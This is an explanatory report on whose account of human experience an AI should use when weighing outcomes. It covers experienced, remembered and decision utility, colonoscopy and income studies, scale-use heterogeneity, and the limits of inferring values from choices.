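# Whose Model of Human Experience Should an AI Use When Weighing Outcomes?

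## What an AI has to predict, and whose account it could use

An AI system that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf has to compare outcomes, such as those of two treatments, or of moving to a new city and staying another year in the old job. It can do this by predicting how the people involved will experience each outcome. Psychologists, economists and doctors have argued for decades about how to measure such experiences and whom to ask about them. Machine learning has added a new kind of source, because a trained model can now estimate how a person will feel. These sources often disagree, and an AI's recommendation can depend on which one it uses.

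Valuing outcomes by experience turns part of an ethical question into a factual one. Someone still has to decide whether feelings count and how much they count against other things, but the AI then has to predict how a person will feel, how strongly, and for how long. An AI with good values can still get this prediction wrong. Two systems with identical values can recommend opposite treatments if one predicts that a patient will be miserable after an operation and the other predicts that she will cope. These predictions are also hard to check, because the patient can report how she feels only after the decision, and only about the option she chose.

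*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes an early attempt to build this into a model. Researchers trained models to score short scenarios for pleasantness, using about 23,000 pairs of examples, and checked whether the scores ranked scenarios as people did. Those people were judging descriptions of events, not living through them. Companies now ask for something broader. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate desires, final goals and autonomy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. Neither company equates benefit with pleasant feelings, but a system probably can't weigh someone's long-term flourishing without some expectation of how things will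 turn out for them. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that providers offer an opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being, but they note that training signals rarely capture outcomes such as regret, which appear days or weeks after a conversation.

Philosophers disagree about whether experience is the right thing to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts the theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in ways that don't reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience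 you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in without knowing it. Many people would refuse because they want to write the novel, and the machine would give them only the feeling of having written it. On desire and objective-list theories, experience is only part of what matters, though it usually remains a part, since people want to feel well and a list can include pleasure. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), which advocates AI that supports human flourishing, warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. Even *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which argues for bringing the measurement of pleasure and pain back into economics, limits its analysis to cases where a "separate value judgment" has already made experience relevant. In those cases, an AI would still need to forecast what people will experience.

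### Four kinds of utility

"Utility" is the economist's word for how good an outcome is for someone, and it has several meanings that are easy to run together. Kahneman and colleagues pulled them apart:

- Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience is while the person is living it.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad someone expects it to be.
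- Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which an observer infers from the choice itself.

(In the paper, "experienced utility" is a wider heading that also takes in memories, and the feeling of a single moment has its own name, instant utility.)

All four measures can differ for a single holiday. Suppose a woman books a week by the sea and expects it to be an 8 out of 10 (her predicted utility). During the week her phone prompts her at random moments to rate how she feels, and because of rain and queues her ratings average 5.5 (her experienced utility). A month later she remembers the week as a 7 (her remembered utility). The next year she could take a city break of a kind she remembers as a 7.5, but she returns to the sea because her friends are going. Someone who saw only her bookings would infer that she values the sea holiday more than the city break, and so would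 rate it above 7.5.

Those numbers are invented, but Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) collected real ones from 41 American students for *What to Do on Spring Break?*. The students predicted their enjoyment two weeks before the holiday, rated their experience on a handheld device seven times a day while they were away, and recalled the holiday a few days and then four weeks after it. At the end they rated how much they would like to take the same trip again. The students predicted and remembered more good feeling, and also more bad feeling, than they reported during the holiday. The researchers suspect that people picture the notable events and leave out the many neutral moments in between. When they analysed prediction, experience and memory together, only memory was directly linked to the wish to go again. The sample is small and the study didn't measure actual bookings, but the result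 suggests that an AI which learned from people's repeat bookings would learn more about how they remember holidays than about how the holidays felt.

Economists have usually inferred utility from people's choices, partly on the assumption that people who want to feel good will choose whatever makes them feel good. Kahneman and colleagues offer a counterexample. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so they have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. Someone who saw only his choices and never heard him gasp would conclude that he does not mind the shock. Kahneman and colleagues think that people with normal memories are closer to this man than economists assume, because people can learn from their past only what they remember of it.

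The toaster example matters for AI because alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act on human values, also mostly starts from choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the dominant practice as treating preferences, which researchers often infer from behaviour, as an adequate stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found a utility-maximising framework in most of the alignment papers it sampled. Both works object to the practice for reasons that go well beyond feelings. The toaster example supports a narrower objection, that choices could be an inaccurate measure of feelings even if feelings were all that mattered.

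### Adding up the moments

A momentary rating covers an instant, while a treatment or a job lasts for years. Kahneman and colleagues get from one to the other by adding. If *u*(*t*) is how good or bad the person feels at time *t*, the total experienced utility of an episode that lasts from 0 to *T* is

*U* = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*.

This total is the area under the curve of feeling, with area below zero counting as negative. In practice, one multiplies each rating by how long it lasted and adds the results, so two hours at +3 and half an hour at −4 come to 6 − 2 = 4. Ten minutes of pleasure can therefore outweigh an hour of pain only if the pleasure is more than six times as intense.

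The authors derive the rule from axioms, and it holds only as far as these assumptions do:

- There is a neutral zero, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and adding a neutral stretch to an episode changes nothing. Without a zero there is no way to compare a long episode with a short one.
- The scale stays constant, so that a 6 means the same in every episode under comparison. The authors expect this to fail when the situations are radically different, as between a person's infancy and adulthood.
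- Periods are separable: if one stretch is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after. This sounds false, since a strenuous walk is worse after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. But the assumption is about feelings and not activities, and the tiredness should already show in the ratings of the walk.
- There is no discounting. An hour at a given level counts the same whenever it happens, so the order of good and bad periods makes no difference. Some philosophers reject this. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a life which improves is better than one which declines, even if both contain the same total.
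- Ratings are cardinal, meaning that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. If ratings give only the order of moments, one has to convert them with some function *v*, where *v*(0) = 0, and add up *v*(*u*(*t*)) instead. The theorem guarantees that a suitable *v* exists, but someone still has to find it.

A single number may also not be enough to describe a moment. Anderson and colleagues mention a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy at the same time. A pain scale and a happiness scale would give very different curves for the same afternoon.

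### Who could supply the forecast

In this report, an informant is the source whose account of an experience the AI relies on. The person affected can supply several kinds of evidence: momentary reports, which are ratings of present feelings given when prompted; life satisfaction, an overall rating of their life; memories; choices; and affective forecasts, which are predictions of how they will feel. Other informants have less information about the person but sometimes more about the outcome.

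| Informant | What the account can draw on | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Their own feelings, memories, choices and expectations | Experience of an outcome they have not yet lived through |
| People who have lived it | What the outcome is like from the inside, including years later | This person's temperament and circumstances |
| A relative | Long acquaintance with the person | The person's private feelings, and often the outcome too |
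| A doctor | Many patients with the same condition | Most of those patients' lives outside the clinic |
| The public | Imagination and scattered acquaintance | Both the person and the outcome |
| A trained model | Accounts from very many people, plus whatever it has about this one | Feedback on how the outcome in fact felt, unless someone collects it |

No row of the table contains everything the AI needs to predict a future outcome, because the person has not lived through it yet. The AI has to rely on an account from either someone who knows the person or someone who knows the outcome, and these accounts tend to diverge over time. Adaptation is the fading of an event's effect on feelings as a person gets used to it. Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect feelings. Someone who overlooks adaptation will show impact bias. Kahneman and colleagues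 suggest that one reason people overlook adaptation is that they imagine the tragedy of becoming paraplegic when they try to imagine the long state of being paraplegic.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a patient has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives her 10 years of life with an impairment, at a quality of *q* out of 100. Treatment B gives her 7 years at a quality of 80. Suppose that a year at 0 adds nothing, and that quality stays constant within each treatment. B then comes to 7 × 80 = 560 and A to 10 × *q*, so A is better only if *q* exceeds 56. The AI asks four informants for *q*.

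| Informant | *q* | Total for A | Total for B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 45 | 450 | 560 | B |
| The patient, who has not had the impairment | 50 | 500 | 560 | B |
| A language model | 55 | 550 | 560 | B |
| People living with the impairment | 70 | 700 | 560 | A |

Which treatment is chosen depends on which informant is used. The gap between the last row and the others matches a common research finding that people with an impairment report better lives than others expect. Three of these numbers are predictions, and only the 70 comes from people describing their current lives.

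If 70 is also right for this patient, the model's error is 15 points and the public's is 25, but both errors lead to B and leave her 140 points worse off. A more accurate forecast would help her only if it rose above 56. Combining the informants does not help either, because a majority vote and the average, 55, both give B. The agreement among the three lower numbers is also weaker evidence than it looks if the model learned its expectations from text by people who have never had the impairment.

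This doesn't establish that the AI should use the 70, because the patient may differ from the people who gave it. Whether her own 50 should prevail because the life is hers is a question of authority, not accuracy. The result also depends on the assumptions behind the sum. If people with the impairment have come to use the scale differently, so that their 70 describes what other raters would call a 55, A's total falls to 550, which is below B's. The neutral point might also be 50, as on a scale from very bad to very good, and each year would then count only by its distance from 50. B would total 7 × 30 = 210, and A would total 10 × 20 = 200 even with the rating from people living with the impairment. All four informants' ratings would then favour B, and the public's 45 would make every extra year under A a loss.

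## What people report about their own experience

Researchers collect first-hand reports, such as the 70 in the treatment example, with four main instruments. These differ mostly in how much the person has to remember and sum up.

| Instrument | What the person does | What researchers take it to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary report | Rates present feelings whenever a phone prompts | Experienced utility |
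| Day reconstruction | Divides yesterday into episodes, such as the commute or lunch, and rates the feelings in each | Experienced utility, recovered from recent memory |
| Retrospective rating | Gives one rating for a whole day, week or event after it ends | Remembered utility |
| Life satisfaction question | Rates life as a whole, for example from 0 to 10 | The person's judgement of their life |

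Momentary reports rely least on memory. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) signalled people's smartphones at random moments of the waking day and asked how they had felt just before the signal, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Answering repeated prompts is demanding, and people miss some. For *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) sent 209 adults in Australia nine prompts a day for a week, and on average people answered 71% of them. If people tend to miss prompts when they are driving or too upset to pick up the phone, their average ratings leave those moments out.

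Daniel Kahneman and others introduced day reconstruction in 2004 as a quicker substitute, because a person can cover a whole day in one sitting. Retrospective ratings are quicker still, but they give different numbers for the same people. On a scale from 0 to 100, negative feeling among the participants of Moeck and colleagues averaged 23.7 in momentary reports, 29.5 when people rated each day in the evening, and 31.6 when they rated the whole week at its end. Positive feeling also rose, from 43.4 to 44.6 to 48.9. Like the students on spring break, these people remembered more feeling of both kinds than they had reported at the time. An AI that predicted 24 for someone's negative feeling next week could be almost right or nearly 8 points too low, depending on which measure its designers checked it against.

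Life satisfaction is a judgement, and it can stay the same while feelings change. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about yesterday's emotions and had people rate their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). People reported more happiness and less stress at weekends, but their ladder ratings hardly changed. College graduates rated their lives higher than other people with similar incomes did, but reported almost no more positive feeling. Countries can also rank differently on the two measures. In *Association of experienced and evaluative well-being with health in nine countries*, Ghana and South Africa had the best balance of positive over negative feeling, while Finland had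 the highest life evaluations.

### Remembering pain

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 patients undergoing a colonoscopy, and 133 undergoing a procedure to break up hardened masses such as kidney stones, to rate their pain every minute, as Shadmehr (2013) recounts on his blog. The patients later judged the procedure as a whole. Their judgements reflected the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, while the length of the procedure made little difference. Psychologists call these effects the peak-end pattern and duration neglect.

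*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes the same pattern in people who watched films, including one of an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of a viewer's peak and final ratings predicted their overall judgement well, and length did not appear to have a separate effect.

Two invented procedures show what this can lead to. The table gives pain from 0 to 10 in each minute.

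| Procedure | Pain by minute | Total | Average of peak and end | Average of all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3, 6, 8, 7 | 24 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Long | 3, 6, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The long procedure contains every minute of the short one and then two more minutes of pain. It is worse by the adding-up rule, with a total of 30 against 24, but a patient who remembers the average of the peak and the end will remember it as better. The last column shows that an AI that averaged minute-by-minute ratings instead of adding them would make the same mistake without relying on memory.

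In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the idea in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. Staff learned each patient's assignment only in the final stage of the procedure, and patients didn't know which group they were in. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the standard group. Afterwards, the extended group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 and the standard group at 4.9. The difference was real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

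The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could explain. The gap became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

The trial's extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and their average pain was slightly lower, so average pain multiplied by duration was nearly the same for both groups (about 97 and 99). The trial is therefore good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory, but it doesn't show that patients prefer a larger measured total of pain. The correlations also support duration neglect better than they support a special role for the end. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with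 final pain, which was almost the same as the 0.32 for initial pain. Its correlation with duration was only 0.10. Sedation doesn't seem to explain this weak correlation, because it was 0.01 among patients who had no anaesthetic.

An AI that learned from the ratings patients gave after the procedure would recommend a gentler ending even if it made the procedure longer, while one that added up pain minute by minute would recommend it only if the gentler minutes replaced worse ones.

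### Income and the choice of question

Research on income shows how much the form of a question can matter. Kahneman and Deaton found that people's ratings of their lives on a ladder scale kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income came with a similar gain. Daily emotions improved only up to about $75,000 a year. They concluded that high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness. Eleven years later, Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million momentary reports from 33,391 employed Americans and found no plateau. The slope of reported feeling against log income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

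Killingsworth suspected that yes-or-no questions had produced the plateau some studies found. Even among the poorest people in those studies, over 70% of responses were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, and someone who answered yes could not report feeling any better. On his continuous scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the top.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers facilitating. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) agreed that average happiness keeps rising with log income and that the Gallup questions had in effect measured unhappiness. They compared the questions to a cognitive test that can detect dementia but can't distinguish between healthy people, because most elderly patients pass it easily. They found a plateau, but only among the least happy 15 to 20%. At the 15th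 percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the middle of the distribution happiness rose steadily, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000.

The explanation of the original disagreement has withstood criticism better than the claim about unhappy people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and used a model in which happiness could jump at that point. When he estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object to the interpretation because the people at the 15th percentile among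 high earners are not the same people as those at the 15th percentile among low earners. The analysis didn't adjust for other differences between them, so it can't show what more money would do for an unhappy person.

Newer comparisons between countries support the suspicion about yes-or-no questions. Earlier international studies that used such questions found only weak links between national income and daily emotion. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) used questions with four graded answers in 33 European countries and found that national income correlated 0.85 with emotional well-being and 0.75 with life satisfaction. The questions were about the past week, so the result concerns remembered feelings, and the comparison with worldwide studies isn't exact.

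The difference in happiness between income levels is small. In the phone data, median happiness was about five points out of 100 higher at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, so each doubling of income was associated with little more than one extra point. An AI trained on the yes-or-no answers would tell someone earning $100,000 that a much better-paid job would not improve their daily mood, while one trained on the continuous scale would predict a slight improvement. Both predictions would rest on comparisons between different people, and neither data set records how anyone's mood changed after a raise.

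### People use scales differently

Two people can feel the same and give different numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's habits with two parameters. If *s* is how a person feels on the average respondent's scale, the number they report is

*r* = *a* + *b* × *s*,

where *a* is a "shifter" that moves all of a person's answers up or down and *b* is a "stretcher" that spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose two people both improve from 60 to 80. Someone with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 reports a gain of 20 points. Someone with *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.5 goes from 50 to 60 and appears to have gained half as much.

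To estimate how people differ in their use of rating scales, the researchers gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. People who gave higher numbers on these questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher. Adjusting for differences in scale use and for random response error cut the measured variance in well-being between people by more than half. The adjustment barely changed the links between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but it did change several of the links between anxiety and those characteristics.

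The correction works better for groups than for individuals. Benjamin and colleagues find that, with a realistic number of calibration questions, an estimate of one person's corrected well-being is biased and noisy, so they correct averages, variances and correlations instead. An AI that serves one person at a time needs the individual estimate. It might get one by asking calibration questions over many months. The stretcher, at least, seems stable enough for that, since nearly 90% of its variation between people persisted over about seven weeks, compared with roughly half for the shifter.

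The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) collects two expert evaluations of an interim version of this work. Both evaluators rated it 95, and one called it a "major methodological innovation". The authors plan to revise it with data from another survey, the Understanding America Study.

Some differences in how people use rating scales aren't simple shifts or stretches of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studies people who use only a few focal numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, and finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. Ignoring the habit makes the benefit of education look small or even negative, and the benefit of income look smaller than it is. For pain, *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2025) proposes expressing how bad a pain is in money instead of on a rating scale, and tests this on 330 healthy volunteers. Money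 has the same units for everyone, but a given sum matters less to a rich volunteer than to a poor one, so comparing people's pain this way would still require an assumption about what money is worth to them.

### Whether the answers can be averaged

Even if everyone used a scale in the same way, its steps might not be equal, and the adding-up rule assumes that they are. Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, while half of a second group answers 4 and half answers 9. The second group has the higher average, 6.5. But suppose each step between 4 and 6 is worth 1.25 units of feeling and each step between 6 and 9 only 0.8. Measured from the same 6, the 4 becomes 3.5 and the 9 becomes 8.4, so the second group's average drops to 5.95, below the first group's 6. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some choice of unequal steps can reverse virtually any finding based on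 such scales, except when one group has the larger share of people above every point on the scale.

Economists had been reassured that statistical models designed for ordered answers gave much the same results as ordinary averaging. Fabian and colleagues (2024) show that this reassurance is weak, because the standard model assumes that underlying satisfaction follows a bell curve. If the reported answers do too, that amounts to assuming equal steps between answers, as averaging does.

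How much stretching is plausible is something one can ask people about. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, had about 1,100 people in Britain and the United States answer a life satisfaction question and then drag sliders to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range):

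*C* = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest standard deviation possible).

On a five-point scale, *C* is 0.2 if one step is twice as wide as each of the other three. The average *C* in their preferred analysis was 0.17. A *C* of only about 0.05 is enough to produce the invented reversal above, so there is little reason to trust that comparison of averages.

Published findings were more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some stretching of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but stretching within the average range people reported could reverse only about 25%, and almost none of the main results that were originally statistically significant. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Unemployment still lowered life satisfaction and income still raised it, but the amount of income that would make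 up for unemployment varied widely under plausible spacings. This seriously limits an AI that weighs outcomes, because it often needs to know how much of one thing makes up for another.

### Whether people know how they feel

Correcting for scale use helps only if people know how they feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make large errors about their current experience even when they reflect carefully. Another philosopher, Daniel Haybron, raised a similar doubt about feelings in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), since people can live with a diffuse mood, such as low-level tension, without noticing it. Asking people how they feel in the moment avoids errors of memory, but they still can't report a feeling they don't notice.

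*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares people's reports of their feelings with what they did next, because no one can check a report against the feeling itself. It uses about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over decades. People who gave lower ratings to their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of variables that included income, employment, education and marital status, though often only slightly. For separations in Germany, the rating explained 15.4% of the variation and the whole set explained 15.1%, and both figures include the variation explained by each person's typical behaviour. The relationship between ratings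 and later events was also fairly close to a straight line, which is some indirect evidence that people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal.

These results show that the numbers are not arbitrary, but they answer Haybron less well. Someone who has concluded that a job is bad for them will rate it low and then leave, whether or not they felt bad at work most days. Tension that a person never notices might not affect the rating or the decision. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence also bears less directly on momentary reports of feeling, because they used satisfaction ratings, which are judgements.

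### Reports as training data and as a test

A model trained on people's reports learns to predict their answers to the particular kind of question they were asked. If its developers combine momentary reports, end-of-week ratings and life satisfaction scores under one label such as "well-being", the model will learn a blend that matches nothing anyone has experienced or judged. Keeping the labels separate takes little effort, and it lets the model forecast, for example, that a new job will raise someone's life satisfaction but make their weekdays worse.

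Reports are most useful for comparing options for the same person, because part of the scale-use problem then disappears. Suppose a patient's answers all run 5 points too high. If two treatments last equally long, the error adds the same amount to both and cancels out. But in the earlier example, treatment A lasted 10 years and treatment B lasted 7, so the error would add 50 points to A and 35 to B, favouring A by 15. Her stretcher would also matter if the AI had to weigh her gain against someone else's loss. If an illness changed how she used the scale, her ratings from before and after it would no longer be comparable.

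The same habits affect how to test a model. Absolute accuracy is how close its predictions come to the reported level, and relative accuracy is whether higher predictions go with higher reports. A model that estimated this patient's feelings perfectly would still be 5 points off in absolute terms, but it would rank her good and bad days perfectly. Testing a model on many reports from each person can show whether it has learned what makes that person's days better or worse. A test that compares different people may partly reward it for predicting who uses high numbers.

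People willing to answer prompts for weeks may also differ from the people an AI will advise, and Killingsworth knew of no study using momentary reports that had a representative sample.

An AI also cannot use the reports of patients who chose a treatment to learn how a patient who turned it down would have felt after it, because they may have differed from her to begin with. Random assignment, as in the colonoscopy trial, solves this problem for group averages but not for any single patient.

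## What people's choices show about their experience

People give ratings only when asked, but they make choices all day, and shops, employers and apps record many of them. Choices also involve giving something up, as when someone takes a worse-paid job to live near her friends, whereas rating friendship 9 out of 10 requires no sacrifice. Partly for this reason, economists generally prefer data on choices with real stakes, and they call the preferences they infer from those choices revealed preferences.

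To get from a choice to an experience, an AI has to do five things:

1. List the options the person had.
2. Assume what the person believed about each option.
3. Assume a rule by which people turn values into choices.
4. Find the values that, under this rule, make the recorded choices most likely.
5. Treat those values as a measure of how the options feel.

The steps before the last one yield decision utility. The last step infers experienced utility from it, and choices alone can't justify that inference.

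### From frequencies to values

The simplest rule is that people always choose what they value most. Under this rule, a choice shows which option ranks higher but not by how much, and someone who picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday already contradicts it. Researchers therefore usually let people make mistakes. In the standard version, the Boltzmann model (economists call it logit), the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value:

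*P*(*i*) = exp(*βV*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βV*ⱼ),

where *V*ᵢ is the value of option *i*, the sum runs over all the options, and *β* is how consistently the person picks the better ones. Someone with a *β* of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very large *β* almost never errs. With only two options, A and B, the sum cancels out and one can solve for the difference in value:

*V*(A) − *V*(B) = (1/*β*) × ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)].

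Suppose a woman can commute by train or by car and takes the train on 80 of 100 mornings. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so with *β* = 1 the train is worth 1.39 more to her than the car. If she had taken it on 60 mornings, the difference would be 0.41, and on 95 mornings it would be 2.94. Her true rate is uncertain after only 100 mornings, so the difference in the 80-morning case could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.95 to 2.

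The number also depends on *β*, which can't be inferred from the frequencies. The same 80 mornings give a difference of 0.69 if *β* = 2 and 2.77 if *β* = 0.5. A strong preference acted on carelessly can produce the same choices as a weak one acted on carefully. An AI that used such figures to weigh her interests against another commuter's would face much the same problem as in comparing ratings from two people who stretch the scale differently.

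Her choices between the train and the car also don't show where zero is on the scale of values. If both were 10 points worse, she would still take the train on 80 mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic because it leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The ranking is enough for an AI that only has to pick between the train and the car, but the adding-up rule needs a zero to compare a long journey with a short one.

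A more serious weakness is that the Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, which would make them average out over many choices, but people often repeat the same mistake. A commuter may take the train because roadworks jammed the motorway in the month she started her job and she still believes it is jammed every day. Each further morning on the train then makes the AI more confident in a wrong estimate of her preferences.

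### Different errors, same choices

An AI could try to learn people's errors along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from choices alone. They work in a field called inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover what someone wants from what they do, and they describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which is what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Four pairs that fit the commuter equally well are:

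| Value of the train minus the car | How she chooses | Mornings by train |
|---|---|---|
| +1.39 | Tends to pick what she values more (*β* = 1) | 80% |
| −1.39 | Tends to pick what she values less (*β* = −1) | 80% |
| −0.61 | *β* = 1, but she expects the train to be 2 points better than it is | 80% |
| 0 | *β* = 1, but habit adds 1.39 to the train | 80% |

More data could make some of these less likely. If she moved house and her routine broke, for example, the effect of habit might disappear. But no behaviour could rule out the contrarian in the second row. If all her values were reversed and her planner pursued the opposite of whatever values it received, she would behave the same way in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the AI knows in advance what the person would do in every possible situation. They also prove that any reward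 function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the person's values and always produces the behaviour in question.

Their poker example shows that the same ambiguity can arise without such a strange planner. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. She makes the same call in both cases, even though her aims are opposite. An observer could try to tell which is true by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that behaviour already requires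 assuming a great deal about how people work.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. Here each explanation pairs a person's values with the way she acts on them. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. One pair that is almost this simple says that she values nothing and just acts this way. Another says that she values whatever she happens to do at each moment, which makes her perfectly rational. Reversing the signs of both parts of a sensible pair leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer what a person wants over its opposite.

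A description that most people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to record where the person errs and by how much, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full description would have to include details like these. Their formal results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true description is a single character.

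Designers need an assumption even to rule out the possibility that the commuter wants the opposite of what she picks, which nobody seriously believes. They need further assumptions to settle more realistic questions, such as whether she enjoys the train or just takes it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A designer might assume that people do better than chance in simple, familiar choices, which would rule out the first possibility. Some researchers have assumed a particular bias, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimated it together with the person's values. An AI with the wrong assumptions can be very confident about what a person values and still be wrong.

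An AI that values outcomes by experience would naturally assume that people's reports of their feelings measure what matters. If the commuter felt worse on the train than in the car, only the contrarian and the mistaken forecast would remain of the possibilities in the table, and asking her beforehand how she expected to feel could help tell those two apart. This reasoning holds only if she chooses based on how she expects to feel, and she might instead take the train to reduce her emissions.

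### Where choices and well-being part

Several studies directly compare people's choices with their reports. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, or one that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6. The survey asked people which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life or, in some versions, a more satisfying one.

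Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements mostly went in one direction. In the sleep scenario, 23% of the students who expected a difference in happiness thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. In the representative sample, the figures were 7% and 1%. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people's choices favoured money more than their predictions of happiness did. As a check, the researchers also offered students an apple or an orange, a choice that involves little besides enjoyment, and only 5% of the answers conflicted.

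Agreement was much lower for the kinds of decisions students had named as important in their own lives. Given a choice between following their interests and pursuing a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier following their interests but chose the career, and 3% did the opposite. An AI that inferred expected happiness from choices would therefore be accurate for choices between fruits but inaccurate for choices about careers, where its advice matters more. In the Denver sample, choices conflicted with people's expectations in 17% of cases when they were asked about happiness and 11% when they were asked about life satisfaction, so choices may be a better guide to how people will judge their lives than to how they will feel.

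All of these choices were hypothetical, and the happiness was only predicted. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress that Doesn't Pay*, studied real commutes, using surveys that followed 19,088 people in Germany between 1985 and 2003. Their test relies on the standard economic argument that people who choose well will accept a longer commute only in return for something equally valuable, such as higher pay or a cheaper home. People with long commutes should then be as satisfied with their lives as people with short ones, provided the analysis doesn't adjust for income, since higher pay is one way people are compensated for commuting.

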